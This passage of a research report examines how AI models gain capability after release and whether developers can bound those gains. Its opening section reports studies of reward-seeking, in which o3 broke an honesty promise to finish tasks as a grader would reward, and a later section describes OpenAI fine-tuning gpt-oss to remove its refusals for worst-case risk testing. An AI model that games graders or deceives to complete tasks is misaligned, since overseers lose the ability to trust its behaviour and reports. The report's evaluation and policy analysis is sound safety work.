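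One trait that could spread this way is reward-seeking, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that follows its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separated the two by fine-tuning two copies of a model on invented documents to change their beliefs. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that prefers honesty. The second copy's documents swapped those preferences.

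Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one coding test, the model could finish the task only by breaking a promise to be honest. This is how often it broke the promise:

| | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

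The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it read any documents, so by default it behaved as if the grader valued task completion. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader, while their choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 points.

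*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. Both results can be right, since the models were trained differently. Together they show that reinforcement learning does not always produce measurable reward-seeking.

Variety in training tasks may be one reason the loop makes a model worse. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical model in which each attempt relies either on a skill specific to the task or on reasoning about the reward. If reasoning about the reward helps on average and transfers between tasks at least as well as the specific skills, it becomes the dominant approach once there are enough different tasks. The mathematical model assumes that getting better at one approach does not improve the other, which its author considers unrealistic.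 One reader objected that it also ignores how hard skills are to acquire, which could favor either approach.

Researchers from four organisations have since developed a more general method called "trait selection decomposition", which measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Arguments about why traits spread have so far been mostly qualitative, and Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces the method to give researchers a common way to test them.

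### Telling collapse from a plateau

In the majority-vote experiment, the reward and the model's distance from the starting model both jumped just as its accuracy fell. Comparing several measurements therefore works better than watching the filter's score alone:

| Measurement | Plateau | Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Filter's average score | Levels off | Keeps rising, sometimes suddenly |
| Accuracy on new problems with known answers | Levels off | Falls |
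| KL divergence from the starting model | No sudden change | Can jump |
| Final answers to different questions | Still differ | Can become the same |

Models often lose variety while their accuracy holds steady, so a drop in the number of distinct solutions to the same problem does not by itself show collapse. A small fall in accuracy can also be due to chance. On 1% of the DAPO set (about 174 problems), with one attempt per problem and an accuracy of 30%, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points.

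A biased filter can cause a slower decline with no sudden jump, as in the example that drifted from 10.25 to 9. To catch it, developers need some answers they have checked without the filter, so they can measure in each round how often the filter accepts right and wrong ones. A rising acceptance rate for wrong answers is the warning sign.

Accuracy tests can miss the spread of an unintended trait, because the model may still be getting better at the task. Developers who know which trait to look for can check whether it is more common among the accepted samples than among all the samples. If it is, further rounds will tend to spread it.

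## How much can a model gain after its release?

A released model can become more capable in three ways, even if its developer never changes it again. People can train it further, either directly, if its weights are open, or through a company's tuning service. They can write better prompts, as GEPA does automatically, or build a better scaffold. They can also use more computation on each question by letting the model reason for longer or make more attempts. Self-training combines the first and third ways.

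Later training alone can make a large difference. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* reports that the average evaluation score of OLMoE Instruct, a small open model, rose from 35 to 48 between two versions, with most of the pretraining unchanged.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten extra points on a mathematics test may represent more or less progress than ten on a trivia test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put such gains on a common scale, the compute-equivalent gain:

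CEG = C′ / C.

C is the computation used to train the model. C′ is the computation that ordinary training, without the improvement, would have needed to reach the same score.

For example, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters generated 100 solutions to each school mathematics problem, and a verifier picked one. This system beat a 175-billion-parameter version that used no verifier. The larger model took about 26 times as much computation to train, so the gain was equivalent to increasing training computation more than 26-fold. Where no such pair of models exists, the researchers interpolate. In another experiment, better feedback for the verifier raised a score by 8 points, while 200 times as much pretraining raised it by 20. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of computation, the better feedback was equivalent to increasing pretraining by a factor of 200^(8/20), or about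 8.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning step by step | Over 9 | None | 10 times |
| Learning to use tools such as a calculator | Over 20 | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | Over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Agent that searches through possible actions | Over 10 | None | 80 times |
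| Training on a larger model's explanations | About 10 | 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Training on the model's own checked programs | Over 22 | 0.04% | Unchanged |

These estimates describe models such as GPT-3 and PaLM, so they are now mainly of historical interest. In the last row, which is a case of filtered self-training, the model wrote programming puzzles and solutions, a Python interpreter checked them, and the model trained on the correct ones. The test allowed 100 attempts per puzzle, so the gain went beyond first-attempt reliability. But the comparison model had not been fine-tuned for programming, which makes the gain look larger.

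The measure is unreliable when extra pretraining barely helps, because even a small improvement then seems equivalent to a huge amount of computation. One calculation for a mathematics model gave a gain of 1,200,000, but Davidson and colleagues doubt such figures. Gains from different techniques may not multiply, since two techniques can fix the same mistakes.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) provides a newer estimate by comparing early reasoning models with the ordinary models they probably came from. On difficult science questions, OpenAI's o1 did as well as GPT-4o would have done with about 9 times as much pretraining. Across three benchmarks and several pairs of models, the estimated gains ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. For the Claude models, training and longer thinking contributed about equally,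 so each would account for a factor of about 3 in a tenfold gain. Epoch AI calls the estimates highly uncertain, partly because it had to guess which model each reasoning model started from.

### More computation per question

Longer reasoning can partly replace training. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) compares the best models at different levels of training computation. On one science benchmark, models trained with a tenth of the computation needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score that the more heavily trained models reached with 111,300. That is about 14 times as many, although the post gives the ratio as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25 times. Both figures fall within an earlier estimate of 10 to 100 times.

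Many separate attempts can have a similar effect if a filter can choose among them. Davidson and colleagues report that a small version of the programming model AlphaCode, given a million attempts per problem, beat a version that had about 100 times as much training but was given 1,000 attempts.

Ruiloba Portilla finds that scores level off beyond some number of tokens for models from every half-year studied. How soon this happens depends on the task and the model. On a scientific programming benchmark, the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models gained about five times as much per extra token as the smaller one, but on a test of agents, the smaller model gained at least as much as the larger one.

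### What thousands of fine-tuned models reached

The scores of many later versions of the same starting models provide a broader measure of drift. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) collected scores for about 5,000 existing and 2,000 newly tested models on six benchmarks. Many share a starting model. For instance, 633 of the models on the public leaderboard the paper used came from Llama-3-8B.

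The researchers grouped the models by the pretraining computation C of their starting models. For each benchmark, they fitted a boundary that should lie above 98% of the scores at any given C:

q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + βz))), with z = log₁₀ C.

The boundary rises from y₀ towards a ceiling of y₀ + L, and a and β determine where it rises and how steeply. At 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, the boundary is 54% on the hardest MATH problems and 42% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

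The analysis uses the 98th percentile because a single best score can be misleading. One model built on the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 scored 48% on the MATH problems, while the next best model built on it scored 8%. An isolated result like this may come from overfitting or leaked test questions.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the boundary lasts by fitting it to models from one period and checking it against models from the next three months. On four of the six benchmarks, covering science, general knowledge and several kinds of reasoning, the share of new models below the old boundary stayed within about 2 percentage points of 98%. On MATH, the boundary kept rising, and more new models than expected exceeded the old one. There was a smaller shift of the same kind on the instruction-following benchmark in the earliest comparison.

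An error of 2 points means that twice as many models as intended can exceed the boundary. The measure also counts only how many models exceed it, not by how much.

A longer test included about 2,400 open models released between April 2024 and March 2026. For models released after the leaderboard closed in March 2025, the researchers separated those built on old starting models from those built on new ones. The first group is most relevant to drift because it shows newer methods applied to existing weights. The old boundaries still covered the best scores in the full set, with some exceptions. The main ones were on MATH, where the boundary rose mostly for starting models with the most pretraining. The paper shows the old and new starting models separately only as fitted curves, which makes it hard to tell how much of the rise came from the old ones.

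Mathematics also leaves more room for later training. Starting models already score close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, but far below it on MATH. In a related fit, the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model rises over the period from 3% to 94% on MATH and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. These figures compare different starting models, and newer ones may have had better pretraining, so they overstate how much the attainable score rises for any single model.

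### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Leaderboards record only what people have tried, and a determined group might achieve much more. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to measure the worst that such a group could do with it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used further reinforcement learning to remove the larger gpt-oss model's refusals and make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

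The model's biology scores rose substantially after fine-tuning, partly because it stopped refusing to answer. The released version had scored zero on one test because it refused, so that part of the rise doesn't show new ability. The fine-tuned model scored below OpenAI's o3 on three of four internal biology tests and one point above it on the fourth. The two scored about the same on outside tests.

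In cybersecurity, the training made little difference. The original model had not refused these tasks, and it failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. It had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, which left less for a similar method to add. Other approaches, including training on a stronger model's successful attempts, added at most four percentage points.

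OpenAI had placed o3 below "High", its threshold for models that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was weaker than o3 on average and at most slightly ahead of other open models in biology. Wallace and colleagues therefore concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

OpenAI was assessing its own product, but it disclosed the study's weaknesses in the paper. The training sets were small and the scaffolds simple, so a better-prepared attacker might get more from the model. The researchers also did not fine-tune the open models they used for comparison, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, so they underestimated how capable those models could become.

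The comparison is also out of date. By late 2026, people could download newer open models such as DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, so gpt-oss adds less to an attacker's options. Better methods may also have made the same weights more capable. For example, TTT-Discover set its mathematical records in 2026 by training gpt-oss-120b. Those records are weak evidence about biology or cybersecurity, but they show that an estimate of a model's worst case can become outdated even though the weights stay the same.

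### Scaffolds written by stronger models

In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong "builder" models write scaffolds for weaker "target" models. The tasks were four sets of theory-of-mind questions, about what the characters in a situation know, believe or want. Each builder received 5% of the questions with their answers and could include any prompts and code in its scaffold. The researchers then tested the finished scaffolds on 3,900 questions.

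Scaffolds from five builders raised the mean score of GPT-5.4-mini from 0.488 to 0.750 and that of Gemini-3.5-flash, a stronger model, from 0.761 to 0.871. Gemini-3.5-flash had fewer mistakes to fix, and the scaffolds lowered its score in 9 of 20 combinations of builder and benchmark. In the full set of runs, the best scaffold brought GPT-5.4-mini to 0.912, close to the 0.939 it reached with a human-designed scaffold.

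Some of the improvement came from correcting basic failures. On one benchmark with two possible answers to each question, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.412 without a scaffold, which is worse than guessing, so it may often have given answers in the wrong form. Much of the rest came from ordinary code. One scaffold scored 0.879 by answering essentially every question with fixed rules, so it would have scored about the same with any model. Such rules work only where the questions follow a regular pattern. The best scaffolds still made many errors on questions about what one character thinks another believes, especially when the story involved deception.

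Training a model on a scaffold's results does not always replace the scaffold. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) trained models to reproduce the results of scaffolded ones, and the trained models performed worse than scaffolded models of the same size. Larger trained models, longer reasoning and simpler scaffolds narrowed or closed the gap. The paper also proves, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that a scaffold that runs a search can solve problems that a model limited to short reasoning cannot. Fine-tuning a model before release may therefore miss gains that a later scaffold would bring.

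### Outside help and self-training

Many of these gains depend on a stronger model. Qian and colleagues measured the gain without one by having GPT-5.4-mini build its own scaffolds. On two coding platforms, these raised its score by 17 to 22 percentage points, to 0.706 and 0.656. With scaffolds from other builders, its score averaged 0.754 and 0.802, another 5 to 15 points higher. Even the self-built scaffolds relied on outside information, because the model could see some of the correct answers.

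Filtering helps even when a stronger model supplies the solutions. In one programming experiment that Davidson and colleagues describe, a small model's score rose from 7.5% to 21.5% when trained on all of a larger model's solutions, and to 38.2% when trained on only those that an interpreter had verified.

The larger studies do not isolate the effect of self-training. The leaderboard models were trained with many different methods, and some of OpenAI's training data for gpt-oss came from o3. The older experiment with self-written programs provides the clearest evidence in these studies for self-training alone, with a compute-equivalent gain of over 22.

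The two sources of improvement also become available at different times. A tester can run a self-training loop on the day of release, because the model and the filter already exist. If the release is the most capable model available, no stronger model can teach it yet, but newer models that overtake it could later teach it or build scaffolds for it. Most people with access to a stronger model would use it directly. Transferring its abilities to an older open model is more useful to someone who wants to avoid the stronger model's price, monitoring or refusals.

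## Can a released model's later gains be bounded in advance?

A developer that could set an upper bound on a model's later gains would know at release how strong the model's safeguards need to be. The four main candidates for such a bound are the starting model's pass@k with a large sampling budget, a trial training run, a statistical boundary based on pretraining computation, and a safety margin added to test scores.

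### Sampling the starting model

Suppose a tester runs a model 1,024 times on a dangerous task and every attempt fails. By the rule for straight failures given earlier, the model's success rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. This bounds how often someone would succeed with the same model and prompt. To use it as a limit on later gains, the tester must also assume that training will never teach the model something it practically never does at release.

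Even ordinary sharpening could greatly raise a success rate of 0.29%. At that rate, 64 attempts have a 17% chance of including a success. The filter from the earlier example multiplies the odds of success by nine in each round, so three ideal rounds would raise the rate to 68%. Lowering the upper limit on the success rate to one in a million would take about 3 million straight failures.

Shared learning across problems is harder to rule out. Suppose a task has three independent steps and the model gets each right 5% of the time. It completes the whole task about once in 8,000 attempts, so there is an 88% chance that 1,024 attempts all fail. If later training on the separate steps raises each to 80%, the model completes the whole task 51% of the time. A real example is the symbol puzzles, where GRPO on easier levels led to solutions at levels where the starting model had failed all 32,768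 attempts.

Testing the steps separately would have given some warning, since 1,024 attempts at one step would produce about 51 successes. This works only if the tester can guess which steps matter.

### A trial run of training

A trial run can reveal gains from shared learning because the tester trains the model and measures the result. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for tests that approximate what an attacker could get out of a model. Testers use the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If the company plans to release the model's weights, they also fine-tune it. The gpt-oss study was a trial of this kind.

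The test result is an upper limit only if nobody later has a better method, better data or a larger budget than the testers. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company once set 1% of compute as the amount to use for drawing out a model's abilities. In 2024 it replaced this with a general requirement to match the efforts expected of potential adversaries, because specific methods can become outdated.

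A test can miss abilities that a model already has. Anthropic (2026) admits in its log of policy changes that some of its 2024 evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning or picking the best of several answers, though it considered a large underestimate unlikely. OpenAI treats any one-time test as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use.

### A boundary based on pretraining computation

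The statistical boundary described in the previous section is easy to apply, since a tester needs to know only how much computation pretraining used. It rests on the assumption that future developers will do about as well with similar starting models as past ones did.

Even if a boundary set at the 98th percentile is exactly right, about 40 of 2,000 typical versions of a released model will exceed it, and an attacker needs only one. The boundary for mathematics also moved. For a model with more pretraining than any in the data, the boundary is only an extrapolation. Its six benchmarks do not directly measure the abilities that worry developers most, such as help with weapons.

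### A safety margin

Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", in which developers introduce protective measures at a capability level below the one they consider dangerous. The buffer can cover gains from any source, including methods nobody has invented yet, but only if it is larger than those gains, and choosing its size is difficult.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, included a sixfold buffer in training scale. Epoch AI's central estimate for early reasoning models is a gain equivalent to about ten times as much pretraining, which would have exceeded that buffer. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. Its revised policy no longer included the sixfold figure.

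A margin in percentage points is even harder to justify, because it would have had to cover most of the scale to allow for GPT-J's gain on addition.

### The reachable-set argument

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) examines the conditions under which gains must run out. The paper considers an agent that repeatedly revises a program. The agent's reachable set contains every change it could make with its current model, tools and instructions.

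Let V₀ be the program's quality at the start, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let B be the highest quality that the reachable set allows. If round t improves the expected quality by at least η_t, then

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V₀.

For example, if V₀ is 0.4 and B is 0.7, at most six rounds can add 0.05 each. The gains must therefore shrink towards zero while the reachable set stays fixed. The inequality does not determine when this happens, because those six rounds could come first or follow a hundred rounds of almost no progress.

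Gains can continue at a steady rate only if the reachable set keeps growing, and even then they are not guaranteed. On a scale that ends at 1, gains must shrink even if the set grows, so improving at a steady rate indefinitely also requires a measure of quality with no maximum. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a fixed maximum is the main difficulty.

Their second claim is that an agent might enlarge its reachable set by rewriting its scaffold, even with frozen weights. Suppose an agent is stuck because an unreliable test hides whether its changes work. It writes a small script that isolates the fault and keeps the script for later rounds. It can then check changes that it couldn't before. If such rewrites enlarge the set, progress could level off and then resume without any training, though frozen weights would still guarantee an eventual ceiling.

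This second claim is a hypothesis. Nobody has measured whether scaffold rewrites enlarge the reachable set, or whether the weights impose a final ceiling. The proposed ceiling covers only scaffolds that the model itself can build. A person or a stronger model might build a better one, and the fixed-rule scaffold in the theory-of-mind experiment hardly depended on the weights. The ceiling doesn't apply to self-training that updates the weights, since training can raise it.

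### The evidence so far and the proposed experiment

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues gave two Claude models four rounds to fix each of 55 real software bugs. The stronger model's best score so far rose by an average of 0.156 in the second round, 0.068 in the third and 0.029 in the fourth. But the program stopped working on a task once it passed, so later rounds had fewer and harder tasks left.

They also examined 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a company. In 70% of the sessions with more than one saved change, the amount of code changed fell as the session went on. The same pattern appeared in 9,395 sessions of human programming from before AI tools, so it may reflect how people and agents normally edit code.

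Running more agents does not raise the ceiling in this theory. Picking the best answer from several agents can only reach the best agent's ceiling sooner. A majority vote could do better if the agents failed on different tasks, but on 23 of the 55 tasks, a majority of 30 agents based on the two Claude models failed.

To test the hypothesis, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment that they have not run. It would keep one model fixed and give it four scaffolds in turn:

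1. The agent has no tools.
2. It can run tests.
3. It can also search for and retrieve code.
4. It can also write new tools during a run and keep them for later rounds.

Every version would attempt the same tasks for the full number of rounds, even after a success. The researchers would record the gain per round and the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts. If the hypothesis is right, each of the first three versions should level off, but at a higher point when a new tool expands what the agent can do. Only the fourth could level off and then rise again within a run. If all four solve the same share of tasks, the scaffolds did not measurably expand what the agent can do. If every version slows down as human programmers do, ordinary editing would explain the pattern.

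Earlier experiments showed that better scaffolds raise a fixed model's scores, but they mostly leave open whether the original scaffold would have solved the same tasks with many more attempts, which is why the comparison at large k matters.

### How far a tester can rely on a plateau

There is a reasonable case for using plateaus to bound later gains. Many of the loops in earlier sections levelled off within about three rounds, so a short trial can show most of the gain a given method will produce. Models that have already had extensive reinforcement learning may have less left to gain from more of it, as gpt-oss did in cybersecurity. The reachable-set argument is another reason to expect gains to shrink when the model, tools and filter stay the same.

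The argument against such a bound is that people who obtain a model can change all of these, and such changes restarted progress in some of the stalled loops described earlier. Performance can also stay flat before it improves. In the path-finding puzzle, a tester who ran plain reinforcement learning for 200 steps would have seen the score stay at zero, although revised prompts could have started progress much sooner.

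A plateau is therefore good evidence about one method over a limited period. That may be enough for a developer that can test again in six months and withdraw the model if necessary. If the weights are downloadable, a forecast based on the plateau would have to hold for as long as people keep copies.

### Closed weights, tuning services and open weights

| | Closed weights | Tuning service | Open weights |
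|---|---|---|---|
| Who can train the weights on filtered samples? | The developer | The developer, and customers within the service's limits | Anyone with enough computing power |
| Who can search for better prompts and scaffolds? | The developer and its customers | The developer and its customers | Anyone |
| What can the developer observe? | Requests and answers | Requests, answers and uploaded training data | Almost nothing once people run their own copies |
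| Can the developer reverse the release? | Yes, by changing or withdrawing the model | Yes, by withdrawing the service and the tuned models | No |

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, illustrate the last row with two OpenAI releases. When an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI restored an earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Casper and colleagues add that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers of open models can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning expensive.

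A tuning service falls between publishing a model's weights and withholding them. A customer can sample answers, filter them on a private computer and upload those that pass as training data. The developer sees the data but not the filter, and each example may look harmless. The developer can still test the tuned model before the customer uses it. Casper and colleagues also discuss staged release, in which a developer offers partial access before publishing the weights. Offering a tuning service first could let many outsiders try filtered self-training while the developer can still stop it.

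Closed weights do not prevent all later gains either, because customers can improve their scaffolds. The developer sees customers' requests but not all of the software that produces them.

Future models may also keep learning while people use them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that a safety test would then describe a version of the model that is no longer in use. It suggests logging what the model has learned and limiting how far it may drift from the tested version before a new evaluation.

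But a limit on average drift could miss a dangerous change. Raising a task's success rate from 1 in 100,000 to certainty requires a KL divergence of about 17 bits on that task. If one prompt in 10,000 concerns the task and nothing else changes, the average divergence over all prompts is less than 0.002 bits. A useful limit would therefore require measuring drift on dangerous tasks separately.

### When companies reassess their models

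Under the version of its policy that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic promises a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For internal models whose risks significantly exceed those in earlier analyses, it allows itself 30 days to publish one. A better scaffold for an existing model does not by itself require a separate analysis, though the next regular report could cover it.

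Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues say this policy has a different rule, which requires reassessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Anthropic introduced that rule in October 2024, but it now appears only in the policy's changelog.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a wider set of triggers. It covers new frontier models, agent systems that substantially advance the frontier, updates with unexpectedly large gains, and significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as enabling fine-tuning or releasing the weights. However, OpenAI says in a footnote that versions fine-tuned from a model below the "High" risk threshold will ordinarily need no additional safeguards unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain, a default that works only if someone is looking for such gains.

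The framework dates from April 2025. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version was in preparation. OpenAI was still applying the existing framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* the first model to reach the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI promises to update the risk report if the original reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold, for instance because further post-training has materially changed the model's abilities. Every six months, the company also decides whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It can skip an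 update if the model's abilities have not materially changed, or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

### How they set margins

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives a numerical margin for later gains. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required models without stronger safeguards to be "sufficiently far away" from its capability thresholds. The 2026 policy relies on written arguments about risk. OpenAI refers to "appropriate safety margins", and the one concrete practice it gives is that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. That practice allows for uncertainty about what a model can do now, but it doesn't specify how much room to leave for later training.

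Such wording is hard for outsiders to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Without that definition, nobody can tell whether a margin is large enough. The scores predate the 2026 revisions, and Stelling and colleagues note that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

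### How the law counts later training

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. Developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of one, and large developers must explain how they decide what counts as substantial. Large developers face fines of up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, although Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what would count as a violation.

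The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 address when someone who modifies another company's model becomes responsible for the result. Their indicative threshold is a modification that uses one third as much computation as training the original model.

Self-training can use far too little compute to reach such thresholds. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would still be below California's limit after 1% more training. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute used in the original training, so many more people can do it than can pretrain a model. In their example of a model that learned from its own checked programs, the European threshold is over 800 times the compute used for the extra training.
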